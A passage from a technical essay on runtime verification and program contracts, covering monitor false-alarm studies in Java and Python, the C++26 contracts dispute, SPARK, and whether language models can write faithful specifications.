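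The rule involves two events. A call to `os.access`, which checks permissions, is a "check", and a call to `open` is a "use". PyMOP first instruments the program, which means adding code that signals an event whenever either call happens. It can do this by replacing Python's own functions with versions that do the same job and also signal the event.

PyMOP then has to work out which events belong together. Suppose a program does the following:

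1. checks file B
2. opens file A
3. checks file B
4. checks file A

The program never uses a file after checking it, but a monitor that ignored the file names would report a violation because a check of B comes before the use of A. PyMOP avoids this mistake by trace slicing, which splits the trace (the whole sequence of events) into a separate slice for each file. The slice for A is "use, check" and the slice for B is "check, check".

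Each slice has its own monitor. A check moves the monitor from its starting state to "checked", and more checks leave it there. A use in the "checked" state moves it to "violation". If the first event is a use, the monitor moves to a harmless state. Neither monitor for the slices above reaches "violation", so PyMOP reports nothing. When a monitor reaches that state, PyMOP prints a message to help the programmer find the cause.

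Shen and colleagues found a real violation in mycli, a popular command-line program for working with MySQL databases. One of its functions checked a password file and then opened it. The researchers sent the developers a version without the check, and the developers adopted it. In another project, the check and the use were in different functions, so a programmer reading either one alone would have seen nothing wrong.

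### Rules about several objects

Many rules for Java concern more than one object. For example, a Java program can create a list that several threads (parts of the program that run at the same time) can share safely. A thread that goes through the list item by item must lock it first, or another thread may change it partway through. The thread gets the items from an iterator, a separate object that supplies them one at a time, so the monitor has to follow the list and its iterator together.

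Creating the shared list is an event that involves only the list, creating the iterator involves both objects, and getting an item from the iterator involves only the iterator. The slice for a given list and iterator contains every event whose objects all belong to that pair. If a program creates two iterators for the same list, the event that created the list goes into both slices.

In the general notation, θ stands for an assignment of actual objects to a rule's parameters, such as "list = L1, iterator = I1". An event with the assignment θ′ belongs to the slice for θ if θ′ ⊑ θ, which means that θ gives every parameter assigned by θ′ the same object. *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) describes how JavaMOP, the best-known tool of this kind for Java, implements the technique. When an event arrives, JavaMOP updates the state of every monitor concerned and then discards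 the event, so it doesn't store the slices.

A monitor can reveal a bug even when the tests pass. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, describe a routine that adds up the numbers in a shared list. It locks the list while creating the iterator but not while using it. The tests almost always pass because the total is right, but the monitor checks the steps the routine took, so it reports a violation.

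### Trying the rules on 200 projects

In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues asked the developers of the monitored programs which violations were bugs. For years before that, researchers had mostly measured how fast monitors ran, and many had assumed that every violation was a bug or decided for themselves which ones were.

They collected 182 handwritten rules about the correct use of Java's standard library, which other researchers had based on statements in the library's documentation about what programmers must or should do. They also used 17 mined rules, which a program had inferred from records of how existing software used the library. They ran JavaMOP on the tests of 200 open-source projects, about 18,000 handwritten tests in all, plus 2.1 million that a tool generated. All the handwritten tests passed before monitoring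 began.

With all 182 handwritten rules switched on, the tests took 4.3 times as long on average as they did without monitoring, and about 34 times as long in the slowest project. Most test suites were short, so the average increase was only 12.48 seconds.

The handwritten tests produced 5,263 violations of the handwritten rules, counting each rule once per place in the code. The researchers set aside 21 rules, mostly because they were faulty or could not reveal real bugs. Two of them flagged every call to certain routines. Another produced 2,348 violations of a condition that a tool could easily check without running the program. The researchers inspected every violation of the remaining rules, including those from generated tests, and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined rules. Two people normally judged each violation separately, then compared their conclusions.

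| Result of inspection | Handwritten rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 110 | 4 |
| False alarm | 530 | 186 |
| Undecided | 12 | 10 |
| False-alarm rate, leaving out undecided cases | 82.81% | 97.89% |

The false alarm rate of 82.81% makes the handwritten rules look better than they are because it leaves out the 21 worst rules. Those rules produced about 90% of the violations in the handwritten tests. If all those violations were false alarms, the rate for those tests would be about 98%.

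The 114 real violations came from 97 different bugs, because some projects shared the same faulty library. Developers had already fixed two of the bugs. The researchers reported the other 95, and developers accepted 76 and rejected 3. Developers had not yet decided on the remaining 16 when the paper appeared.

Legunsen and colleagues spent more than 1,200 hours inspecting the violations and reporting the bugs, or about 16 hours for each accepted bug. The first two reviewers each spent between 4 and 54 minutes on a violation. The team spent the rest of the time settling disagreements, preparing repairs and corresponding with developers. The researchers had not worked on any of the 200 projects, so a project's own developers could probably judge a violation faster. But the researchers did much of the developers' work by sending finished repairs, and they acknowledged that developers running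 the tool themselves might have ignored some of the same violations.

### A few rules found nearly everything

Only 11 of the 182 handwritten rules found a bug.

| What happened to the rule | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| No program violated it | 119 |
| The researchers set its violations aside | 21 |
| Inspection found no real bug | 31 |
| Inspection found at least one real bug | 11 |

The 119 rules with no violations may still be useful in other projects, but here they could only slow the tests down.

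A single rule accounted for 55 of the 110 real violations. It applies when a program writes data to memory through a stream, which may hold some of the data back temporarily. The program must flush the stream, forcing it to pass everything on, before reading the data from memory. Otherwise the end of the data may be missing.

Of those 55 violations, 37 were in joda-time, a widely used library for dates and times, and 33 of those 37 were in tests that repeated similar code. The developers accepted every report, but commented on one, "While I'm not convinced it is necessary, this will cause no harm." If the 33 are counted as one bug, the total falls to 44 accepted bugs, at about 27 hours each.

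Acceptance is therefore an imperfect sign that a bug mattered, though some developers clearly valued the reports. Apache Gora's developers responded to a report the same day by asking the researchers to check similar code elsewhere in the project. Another team received a repair for one violation and a list of six similar ones, and fixed all six within a day.

The 2.1 million generated tests added little. They led to 18 bugs, all of them missing checks for invalid input.

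### Why so many alarms were false

Many of the rules were too simple. One rule, the field's standard teaching example, requires a program to check through an iterator that another item exists before requesting it. This rule found 4 real bugs and raised 150 false alarms. A program that has just confirmed that a list isn't empty can safely request the first item, but the rule doesn't recognise that check. Avoiding the false alarms would require listing the many other ways a program can establish that an item exists.

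Another rule forbids changing a map while going through it. (A map stores values under keys, as a dictionary stores definitions under words.) Adding a key at that point can cause an error, but replacing the value under an existing key is fine. The rule forbids both, and all nine violations the researchers inspected were false alarms. They asked other JavaMOP developers why anyone would use such a rule. The developers replied that rule writers face "a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity". They can spend time on a precise rule, or write a simple one quickly and remove the false alarms by hand.

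These rules have the opposite fault to a partial contract, because they reject some correct behaviour.

Some false alarms were real but harmless misuses of the library. Two rules about closing a stream unnecessarily produced 113 violations, about a fifth of all false alarms. Closing a stream that is already closed has no effect, so the researchers doubted that developers would accept a change. A stricter reviewer might have counted these violations as bugs, which would have lowered the false-alarm rate without improving the programs much.

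Other false alarms arose because the researchers didn't know the project. They reported that the library XStream used a shared map without locking it, but a developer replied that, according to the documentation, multiple threads shouldn't use XStream during setup. In another rejected report, the program had flushed its stream through a more general type of object. The monitor applied the rule correctly, but the rule was wrong because it didn't watch that type.

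Each rule had a label for how serious a violation would be, but the labels were a poor guide to which violations were real bugs. Rules labelled "error" had a false-alarm rate of 91%, compared with 77% for those labelled "warning". Legunsen and colleagues recommend trying rules on real projects instead of relying on the wording of the documentation.

### The same result in larger projects

Three years after the main experiment, the researchers repeated it on 18 projects that were larger, better maintained and more thoroughly tested. They used only the 161 handwritten rules they had not already set aside. With monitoring, the tests took 7.4 times as long. The researchers inspected all 742 violations and reported a false-alarm rate of 85.95%, although the paper's tables and totals imply rates ranging from 84% to 87%.

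When the paper appeared, the researchers had submitted 75 reports, of which developers had accepted 13 and rejected 16. Developers therefore accepted 45% of the reports they decided on this time, compared with 96% in the main experiment. But 15 of the 16 rejections came from one project, imglib2, and concerned missing checks before requesting an item from an iterator. Its developers liked the idea but thought adding the checks everywhere would clutter their tests. The researchers still consider the missing checks bugs.

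### Faster monitors, the same alarms

Guan and Legunsen measured the slowdown on a larger scale, with 160 rules and 1,544 Java projects. Monitored tests took 23.6 times as long as unmonitored ones on average, with a median of 7.9 times. The median test suite normally finishes in two seconds, so the added time was often small, with a median of about 19 seconds. At the other extreme, one project's tests took 5,003 times as long, and another's took 28.7 hours longer than their usual 47 seconds.

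In 40.9% of the projects, monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds, which Guan and Legunsen treat as acceptable. That threshold is the average increase from the study of 200 projects, not a limit that developers had asked for.

Guan and Legunsen also found that instrumenting the programs took 60.5% of the time, more than checking the events did. In the projects where they could record traces, JavaMOP had created about 3.4 billion monitors, and 99.87% of these received the same events, from the same lines of code, as an earlier monitor. If a loop creates a million short-lived objects, for example, JavaMOP may create a million monitors for them, even though the first is enough to find the bug during testing.

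Several newer techniques avoid some of this repetition:

- LazyMOP stores each distinct trace once and checks it at the end of the test run. Guan, d'Amorim and Legunsen (2025), in *Faster Explicit-Trace Monitoring-Oriented Programming for Runtime Verification of Software Tests*, found it up to 4.9 times as fast as an earlier tool that stores traces, and 1.9 times as fast on average.
- Valg learns during the test run whether creating another monitor is likely to reveal anything new. In one program it created 2 monitors where JavaMOP had created 68 million. Kim, Dutta and Legunsen, in *Faster Runtime Verification during Testing via Feedback-Guided Selective Monitoring*, report that it was up to 20 times as fast as JavaMOP and kept 99.6% of the violations.
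- FineMOP looks at what programmers have changed since the last version and checks only the rules that the changes could affect. In tests on 1,104 versions of 68 projects, Jiang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analyses for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification*, found it up to 4.86 times as fast as two older techniques of this kind. It found 99.68% of the new violations that they found.

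All three aim to report the same violations in less computer time, so they keep the false alarms along with the bugs, and someone still has to spend up to an hour on each violation. LazyMOP could eventually shorten that work too, because it has the whole sequence of events in a violation. JavaMOP reports only where the last event happened, so a person has to reconstruct the earlier ones. LazyMOP's developers have not yet tested whether having the sequence makes investigation quicker.

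### Fewer false alarms in Python

The Python study by Shen and colleagues had a much lower false-alarm rate. They wrote 73 rules, using the same method that produced the Java rules, and monitored 290,133 tests in 1,463 projects. With monitoring, the tests took 12.3 times as long on average, and the median was 5.8 times. PyMOP now has 81 rules, according to *PyMOP A Runtime Verification Tool for Python* (2026).

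They inspected 240 distinct violations and classified 121 as real bugs, 103 as false alarms and 16 as too hard to judge. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 42.9%, but this counts the undecided cases in the total. Leaving them out, as the Java study did, gives 46%.

| | Java, 200 projects | Java, 18 projects | Python, 1,463 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 182 | 161 | 73 |
| Average test time, as a multiple of unmonitored time | 4.3 | 7.4 | 12.3 |
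| Violations inspected | 652 | 742 | 240 |
| False-alarm rate | 82.81% | 85.95% | 46% |
| Bugs reported | 95 | 75 | 93 |
| Accepted | 76 | 13 | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 | 16 | 12 |

(One of the 95 reports in the first column came from a mined rule.)

Shen and colleagues spent about 200 hours inspecting, repairing and reporting, or 4.5 hours for each bug that developers confirmed or fixed, less than a third of the time per bug in the main Java experiment. PyMOP also led them to four bugs in the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Python's developers had fixed one and confirmed two more when the paper appeared.

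Part of the improvement depends on what counts as a bug. The researchers chose not to report 28 of the 121 bugs. In ten of these cases the programmer had broken the rule on purpose, for example to test how the program handles misuse, and in six others a fix would have made no difference. Counting these 16 as false alarms raises the false-alarm rate to 53%.

Two simple rules also produced 57 of the 93 reports and 24 of the 44 acceptances. One flags programs that search a list for an item, because searching a set is faster. The other requires programs to give their random number generators a fixed starting value so that results are repeatable. Developers may be glad to know about both faults, but neither normally makes an answer wrong. The main Java experiment excluded eight rules because they could reveal only performance problems at best.

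The 240 violations were also selected from several thousand, and the paper doesn't describe them as a random sample. The Python rules may well be better than the Java ones, but the comparison can't show by how much. No later study seems to have found a lower false-alarm rate for the Java rules.

### Sorting the alarms

Even if the rules stay the same, developers may be able to start with the violations most likely to be real bugs. *Prioritizing Runtime Verification Violations* (2020) describes RVprio, a tool trained on 1,170 violations that people had already classified. It ranked violations by this likelihood and placed 88.1% of the real bugs in the top quarter of the list.

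If 15% of all violations are real, then about 53% of those in the top quarter are, compared with about 2% of the rest. A team that inspected only the top quarter would do a quarter of the work and miss about 12% of the bugs. That trade-off is good for ordinary bugs but poor if a single missed violation could be disastrous.

People now use language models for this kind of sorting, though the clearest results are for static analysis, in which a tool looks for bugs by reading a program without running it. Static analysis also produces many false alarms. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, more than 76% of the alarms were false and each took 10 to 20 minutes to inspect, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026).

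Letting a model make the final decision can be risky. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) reports a test on 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. When GPT-5.5 decided which warnings to dismiss, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the real bugs, depending on the method. The paper's own system, EVIDENT, uses the model to write code for testing each warning but doesn't let it make the final decision. EVIDENT dismissed none of the real bugs and up to 102 of the 160 false alarms. Dismissing 102 would reduce the share of warnings that are false alarms from 80% to 59%. But with only 40 real bugs in the test, a system that usually misses a few percent of real bugs could easily have missed none here.

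### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

A monitor can be right about nearly every run of a program and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of runs are bad, that a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs, and that it also raises an alarm on 5% of the good ones. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 90 of them.
- 9,900 runs are good, and the monitor raises an alarm on 495 of them.
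- Of the 585 alarms, 90 are real, which is about 15%.

About 85% of the alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor flags only 5% of good runs. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the team will spend about 290 hours to find 90 bad runs.

In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs that the monitor catches and *f* the share of good runs that set it off, then the share of alarms that are real is

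*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here is how the result changes if one of the numbers is different:

| Change | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The monitor catches every bad run | 17% |
| It raises an alarm on 1% of good runs, not 5% | 48% |
| It raises an alarm on 0.1% of good runs | 90% |
| Only 0.1% of runs are bad, not 1% | 2% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, but catching more bad runs hardly does. False alarms are difficult to reduce when there are many rules, because each rule adds its own. If 100 rules each independently raise a false alarm on one good run in 2,000, about 5% of good runs will set off at least one rule.

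The result is close to the rate that Legunsen and colleagues found, but only by coincidence. They counted places in the code rather than runs, and a faulty rule tends to raise the same false alarm at the same place every time. A developer can investigate such an alarm once and then ignore it. This is harder with AI agents, because their runs often differ.

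## Why did contracts not spread further?

The best-supported explanation is that types, tests and exceptions already do much of what ordinary contracts do, with less effort. Slow checks, outdated tools and departing sponsors also mattered, but each of these explanations has a counterexample. The committee that maintains C++ had a different problem, because its members have argued for years about what a program should do when a check fails. In 2026, the first ballot to approve a new version of the language failed because of contracts.

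### Who pays and who benefits

A programmer who writes a postcondition spends time on it now, while much of the benefit goes to the people who call the routine or maintain it later. If the postcondition fails, it also exposes the programmer's own mistake. Programmers have more reason to write preconditions, because a failed precondition points to a mistake in somebody else's code. Among programmers who are not committed users of contracts, preconditions do outnumber postconditions, as we would expect if programmers mostly write the contracts that help themselves.

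The data on code ownership also loosely fit this explanation. Developers who add assertions to a routine tend to have made a larger share of the changes to it, and people who expect to keep working on a routine have more to gain from checks in it.

Programmers may skip contracts because the benefits go mostly to other people, but this is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured who gains from a contract. Testing habits don't fit this explanation well. Few Python programmers write property-based tests, even though these help the person who writes them, often within minutes. Programmers write enormous numbers of unit tests, which help later maintainers at least as much as contracts do. Many teams reject code without tests, but few reject code without postconditions, so custom may matter as much as self-interest.

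### Tools that fall behind the language

The separate tools that read JML's comments must also process the surrounding Java code, including every feature that Java's developers add. The early JML tools never fully supported Java 5, which came out in 2004 and introduced generics (classes and routines that work with many types of data).

David Cok built a replacement, OpenJML, by extending the OpenJDK project's Java compiler so that he would not have to write and maintain another one. This helped, but the extension still had to change whenever the compiler's internals did. OpenJML stayed on Java 8, released in 2014, until 2021, when Cok described an update to Java 16. For several years, a team that wanted JML had to give up newer Java features or do without the main tool.

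Lagging tools can explain why a team would abandon JML, but not why most teams never tried contracts. Java's "assert" keyword has been in the language since 2002, and every Java compiler supports it, but only 30% of the popular programs that Dietrich and colleagues examined had ever used it. Low adoption may also have caused the tools to lag, because a notation with few users attracts few people to maintain its tools. OpenJML has been largely the work of one developer.

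### Sponsors that lose interest

Microsoft tried contracts for C# twice. The first attempt, Spec#, was a Microsoft Research project from the early 2000s that extended the language with contracts, non-null types, and a verifier that tried to prove the contracts before the program ran. Spec# was a separate language with its own compiler, so a team had to leave ordinary C# to use it, and it remained a research system.

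Code Contracts, which grew out of the same research, avoided this problem by being a library. Programmers wrote calls such as `Contract.Requires(people > 0)` in normal C#, and from 2010 the library came with .NET, Microsoft's platform for running C# programs. Postconditions were harder to support because programmers wrote them at the top of a routine, but they had to run at the end. A separate tool therefore rewrote the compiled program to move the checks. This tool relied on the form of the compiler's output, so a new compiler could break it.

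Microsoft released the tools as open source in 2015, and development faded. In its documentation, Microsoft now states that .NET 5 and later versions don't support Code Contracts, and suggests C#'s nullable reference types, which mark the values that may be missing. The library still includes the contract classes, so if a team moves an old program to current .NET, it will normally still compile. But the compiler leaves out calls to `Contract.Requires` like the one above, so the program no longer checks those conditions.

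Microsoft's withdrawal hurt the projects that had adopted Code Contracts. It is a weaker explanation for why contracts in general did not spread, because Eiffel has had the same committed sponsor for about 40 years and is still a niche language. Microsoft may also have stopped investing because too few programmers used the tools.

### The cost of running the checks

Java's designers left assertions off by default so that they would barely slow released programs. Speed is a good reason to leave strong contracts off by default too. When Polikarpova and colleagues gave EiffelBase strong contracts, the number of tests they could run on a class representing integer ranges fell by almost four fifths.

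Checking simple preconditions, however, can catch many bugs with little slowdown. The best evidence comes from Google and Apple, which switched on checks in the C++ standard library, such as whether a list index is within bounds. *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 0.3% across hundreds of millions of lines of code. At Google, the checks led to over 1,000 bug fixes and reduced crashes caused by invalid memory access by 30%. Only five services opted out entirely because of reliability or performance concerns. Only seven other places in the code skipped an individual check, and Google's security team made all seven changes to regain speed in code that was already correct.

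These checks also required no work from most of the programmers who benefited, because a few library developers wrote them for everyone who used the library. But the checks are about as partial as contracts can be. They stop a program from reading outside a list but don't detect whether it read the right item.

So slow checking explains why strong contracts seldom run in released software, but not why contracts that are quick to check are rare, or why programmers don't write strong ones and run them only in tests.

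### Cheaper substitutes

Most contracts require that something isn't null, and a type can enforce this with less work. The programmer marks a value once and the compiler checks every use of it before the program runs. Null checks dominate the preconditions in Android apps written in Java but are rare in those written in Kotlin, where the type system handles null. Microsoft's advice to replace Code Contracts with nullable types makes sense, because most of the C# contracts that Schiller and colleagues examined were similarly basic.

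Guards, which need no special tool, replace many of the remaining preconditions. Unit tests replace some postconditions. In the Python projects that Ravi and Coblenz studied, unit tests caught most of the artificial bugs that the test suites detected.

In EiffelBase, however, strong contracts exposed 62 new bugs that types, partial contracts and long use had missed. Techniques that take less effort would probably not have caught the "funold" bug unless someone had happened to test an insertion at the beginning of a list. Programmers can't easily see what they lose by relying on those techniques, because a bug that nobody has found doesn't show up in any comparison.

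### Too hard to learn?

People who work with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving programs, tend to blame a lack of training. Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 experts for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*. About seven in ten chose poor training of engineers as a reason industry makes limited use of formal methods, and about two thirds chose tools that nobody maintains professionally. In another 2020 survey, Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler questioned 216 people, mostly with experience of critical systems. Respondents generally considered formal methods useful but hard to use. The main difficulties included skills, education and applying the methods to large systems.

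These surveys record the opinions of experts in a method, who are likely to think that others would use it if they understood it. The surveys also cover proof, which is far harder than writing a contract and running it. The student who wrote strong contracts for the C# library DSA learned how in about 8 hours. No survey seems to have asked a broad sample of ordinary programmers why they don't write contracts.

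### What should a program do after a failed check?

Whether a program should stop when a contract is violated depends on the software. A payment system that has just computed a negative balance should probably stop before it sends any money, but when the guidance computer on Ariane 5 stopped, the rocket was lost. Another option is to record the violation and continue, which suits an old program with new contracts because the contracts may be wrong.

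The C++26 design allows all of these. The proposal, whose authors include Rosten, Sandoe and Voutilainen, defines four ways to treat a contract:

| Setting | Does the program check the condition? | What happens if it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | The program continues |
| Observe | Yes | The program calls a violation handler, then continues |
| Enforce | Yes | The program calls a violation handler, then stops |
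| Quick-enforce | Yes | The program stops at once |

The violation handler is a routine that can, for example, write the failure to a log. Programmers can supply their own.

In the original design, the person who wrote a contract could not choose which setting applied. The standard left that choice to the compiler, which in practice means whoever builds the program. According to a guide by wrocpp, a C++ site, GCC, one of the main compilers, enforces contracts by default once a programmer has switched them on, and a single build option changes the setting to any of the other three.

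This flexibility helps the person building the program but creates a problem for the person writing it. Suppose a routine has a precondition that an index is smaller than the length of a list, and the next line reads the item at that index. A bad index stops the program under "enforce", but under "ignore" the program reads whatever lies in memory beyond the list. Switching assertions off is less dangerous in Java, because Java still catches the bad index. In C++, the contract may be the only protection, and someone reading the code can't tell whether it is active.

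Compiling a program can even produce both checked and unchecked versions of the same routine. C++ programmers often put short routines in files that many parts of a program include, and the compiler makes a separate copy for each part. The linker, the tool that joins the parts, keeps one copy and discards the rest, as jmillikin, a commenter on a programming forum, pointed out in a discussion of the November 2025 committee meeting. If one part was built with checks and another without, the linker may keep the unchecked copy. Jmillikin no longer recommends C++ for safety-critical systems unless the developers control all the code.

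One side of this dispute wants contracts as a debugging aid, which should be easy to switch off, while the other wants a safety feature that is impossible to switch off by accident. Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, objected to presenting a debugging aid as a safety feature. In *Violation of Founding principles* (2026), he called the design "bloated and incomplete" and said it takes up about 56 pages of the draft standard. He would welcome a simple design presented as "just a debug aid".

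In November 2026 the committee gave the author of a contract part of the decision, by adopting a label for checks that must always run. The money-sharing function from earlier could use it like this:

```cpp
#include <contracts>

int share(int total, int people)
    pre (total >= 0)
    pre<std::contracts::controls::enforced>(people > 0);
```

The build settings still determine what happens to the check on `total`. But if `people` is zero, the program will never get past the check on `people`, whatever the build settings. For contracts that carry the label, this answers the objection about unreliable protection. It doesn't answer Stroustrup's complaint about complexity, and it gives programmers one more thing to learn.

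### How C++26 lost its first ballot

The C++ committee added contracts to the draft of C++20 in 2018 but removed them in 2019, after late changes to the design broke the committee's consensus. A study group then started again with a smaller design.

The committee adopted the new version in February 2025 and kept it through two more votes:

| Vote in the C++ committee | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
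|---|---|---|---|
| Add contracts to C++26 (February 2025) | 100 | 14 | 12 |
| Complete C++26 (March 2026) | 114 | 12 | 3 |
| Complete C++26 again (November 2026) | 111 | 9 | 8 |

Despite these large majorities, national standards bodies must still approve the finished draft in an international ballot. They had already sent 411 comments on an earlier draft. According to *Are C++ Contracts Ready to Ship in C++26?* (Neațu, 2026), more than 20 of them concerned contracts. In one, Romania said that programmers couldn't rely on the checks being enforced. In March 2026, the responsible subgroup rejected a proposed answer to that comment by 45 votes to 7.

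Requests to remove a feature are common at this stage. *The C++26 NB comments have arrived* (2025) counts 17 for C++20, some of them aimed at major features that survived. In July 2026 the C++ Alliance, an organization that supports C++ development, took the uncommon step of urging the national bodies to vote No. It did so in *Returning C++26 for the Evaluation It Skipped* (Falco, Voutilainen and colleagues, 2026). Ville Voutilainen had also co-written the contracts proposal.

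Every ballot on a draft standard from C++11 to C++23 had been unanimous, but the C++26 ballot failed. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that five national bodies that had never before raised concerns about contracts voted against C++26 because of them. A draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if 26 countries vote, seven can block it, and these five alone were nearly enough.

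The committee spent most of its next meeting, in Brazil in November, on the objections. The members added the always-enforced label, refused to remove contracts, and voted to send the draft out for a second ballot, which had not yet taken place in early December. Dargo (2026), in *Trip report*, found people at a C++ conference in Berlin fairly optimistic, but the committee's convener told them how close C++26 had come to cancellation. Cancellation would have held back the whole release, including features unrelated to contracts.

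Falco and colleagues make two kinds of argument, and the procedural one is much weaker. They say that dozens of small votes added up to a mandate that no single vote had given, and that removing contracts then required a consensus that opponents couldn't assemble. The record doesn't support this. The February 2025 vote was on the whole feature, and a poll on removing it the same month went 60 to 17 against removal.

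Their complaint about experience is stronger. In 2022 and again in 2024, the study group declined to publish contracts as a Technical Specification, a trial version that compilers can offer before a feature becomes permanent. During one ten-month period it handled 63 papers, and it merged most of the changes within a week of publication. The disagreement about failed checks is largely about what programmers will do with the build settings, and a trial would have shown this better than more papers could. Microsoft's compiler still had no support for contracts in its 2026 version.

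The dispute explains why no published C++ standard includes contracts yet. It does little to explain why C++ programmers write few checks. The language has had a simple assertion since it began, but Casalnuovo and colleagues found assertions in only 7.6% of the routines in popular C and C++ projects.

### Where contracts took hold

SPARK is a version of the programming language Ada, restricted so that tools can prove things about programs. Its users write contracts, and the tools try to prove before the program runs that nothing can violate them. Ada gained built-in preconditions, postconditions and type invariants in 2012, and SPARK now uses the same notation.

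One of the largest published examples is iFACTS, which helps British air traffic controllers predict where aircraft will be. Roderick Chapman and Florian Schanda describe it in *Are We There Yet?* (2014), a review of 20 years of SPARK. Its developers proved that its roughly 250,000 lines of SPARK contain no errors of the kind that destroyed Ariane 5, such as a number too large for its place in memory. The tools completed nearly 99% of the individual proofs automatically.

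Regulation partly explains this success. Developers of aviation software must show that they have checked it thoroughly, which is expensive. Since 2011, a supplement to the main international standard has let them use proofs in place of some of the tests. The company that pays to write the contracts can then recover some of the cost by testing less.

Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the chip maker NVIDIA chose SPARK mainly for security. According to a case study by AdaCore, which sells the tools, NVIDIA began trying SPARK in 2018 for firmware, the low-level software built into its chips, and had trained more than 50 developers by 2022. Attackers look for inputs that nobody tested, and a flaw in firmware can be difficult to repair once the chips are in use.

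Aviation and firmware may have adopted contracts because somebody outside the company, an inspector or an attacker, will look for what the tests missed. The risk of serious failures doesn't explain it alone, since much software without contracts carries that risk too, including most banking systems. With so few cases, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Good tools also made a difference. AdaCore maintains both the compiler and the prover as a business, and its customers run projects that last for decades, so it would lose them if the tools fell years behind the language. Microsoft, which sponsored Code Contracts, was much richer, but its income didn't depend on the project.

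SPARK also weakens the objection that checking contracts slows programs down. Once the tool has proved that a check can never fail, developers can leave it out of the released program. The main Ada compiler ignores contracts at run time unless the programmer enables them. Java has a similar default for assertions, which means they may never be checked at all, whereas SPARK's tool has already checked the contracts before the program runs.

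Most SPARK projects don't prove that the program gives the right answers. AdaCore and the defence company Thales define five levels of use, from stone to platinum. They recommend silver, a proof that the program has no run-time errors, as the usual target for critical software. Platinum, a proof of complete correctness, is rare. So SPARK's success is largely a success for partial contracts backed by proof. No one has counted the companies that tried SPARK and gave it up, and many of the published accounts come from its vendors and users.

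### Which explanations hold up

Only two of the explanations rest on good measurements, and they apply to different contracts. Counts of real code show that types and guards have replaced many simple contracts. The slowdowns with strong contracts show that speed is a fair reason not to run them in released software, though the Google figures show that it was a poor reason to avoid simple ones.

The histories of OpenJML and Code Contracts are well documented, but they don't establish whether weak support drove users away or a lack of users ended the support. Probably both happened. The claim that contract writers do the work while others benefit has almost no direct evidence, but it explains more of the pattern than any other claim. It accounts for the shortage of postconditions, the success of library checks that application programmers don't have to write, and the use of SPARK where a proof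 can replace tests. The claim about training is based on expert opinion, and the case of the C# student is slight evidence against it.

No easier method can replace strong contracts, and programmers can avoid slowing down released programs by using them only in tests. The remaining obstacle is writing them, which took weeks even for people who had developed the method. If writing them took much less effort, there would be little reason not to use them in testing. But it would be no easier to agree on what a released program should do when a check fails.

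## Can language models write the contracts?

Language models have made contracts easy to draft, but someone still has to check that a draft specifies the right behavior. Models do best with property-based tests. One agent found valid bugs in popular Python packages for roughly $10 each in computing. Models do much worse at writing full specifications for code that may be wrong. In the most direct study, only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement.

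### Draft, check, repair

Most systems follow the same procedure. A model drafts a specification from the code, a description of the task, or both. A tool then checks the draft, for example by trying to prove that the code satisfies it. If the check fails, the model uses the error message to revise the draft, and the process repeats until a draft passes or the attempts run out.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues asked models to write postconditions for 164 short Python problems, working mainly from descriptions. They checked whether each postcondition accepted the results of a correct program and what share of faulty programs it rejected. GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the problems, and the correct ones rejected up to 81% of the faulty programs on average. Generated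 postconditions also caught 64 old bugs in large Java projects, about one in eight of those tested, according to *Intent Formalization* (2026).

*SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes JML contracts from code. A verifier could prove its contracts for 279 of 385 Java programs, compared with 98 for Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates. SpecGen's contracts also covered more of what a program should do. For a routine that looks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target, the older tools found little more than that the list must exist and that positions can't be negative. SpecGen's postconditions required the two numbers to add up to the target, and allowed an empty answer only if no such pair exists.

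SpecGen stops when the specification agrees with the code. Ma and colleagues wrote that they were describing the "actual behaviors" of programs. That is useful for code that already works, but if the code has a bug, the repair step pushes the specification towards describing the bug.

### A misled specification

Suppose a library wants a routine that calculates how many days late a book came back, and gives 0 if the book wasn't late. The programmer forgets about books that come back early:

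```
days_late (due, returned)
    do
        result = returned - due
```

For a book returned three days early, the routine gives −3 instead of 0. Here are three postconditions that a model might write after seeing the requirement and the code:

| Postcondition | Type | Result for the faulty routine |
|---|---|---|
| The result is returned − due, or 0 if that is negative | Matches the requirement | Violation for every early return |
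| If the book was late, the result is positive | Partial | No violation |
| The result is returned − due | Misled | No violation |

A misled specification describes what the faulty code does instead of what was asked for. The one here is a strong contract, because it allows exactly one result for any two dates. Asking the model for a stronger contract wouldn't help, and a prover would confirm that the routine satisfies this one for every input. A programmer's assertion can fail in the same way when it repeats the programmer's own mistake, but here the model has copied someone else's mistake.

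Repair can turn a correct specification into one that matches the buggy code. If the model starts with the postcondition that matches the requirement, the prover reports a failure. The model could conclude that the code has a bug, but the error message would remain until it deleted the words "or 0 if that is negative" from the postcondition.

### A trial on 903 faulty programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models make this mistake. They drew 1,403 short C programs from people's solutions to 500 programming contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers.

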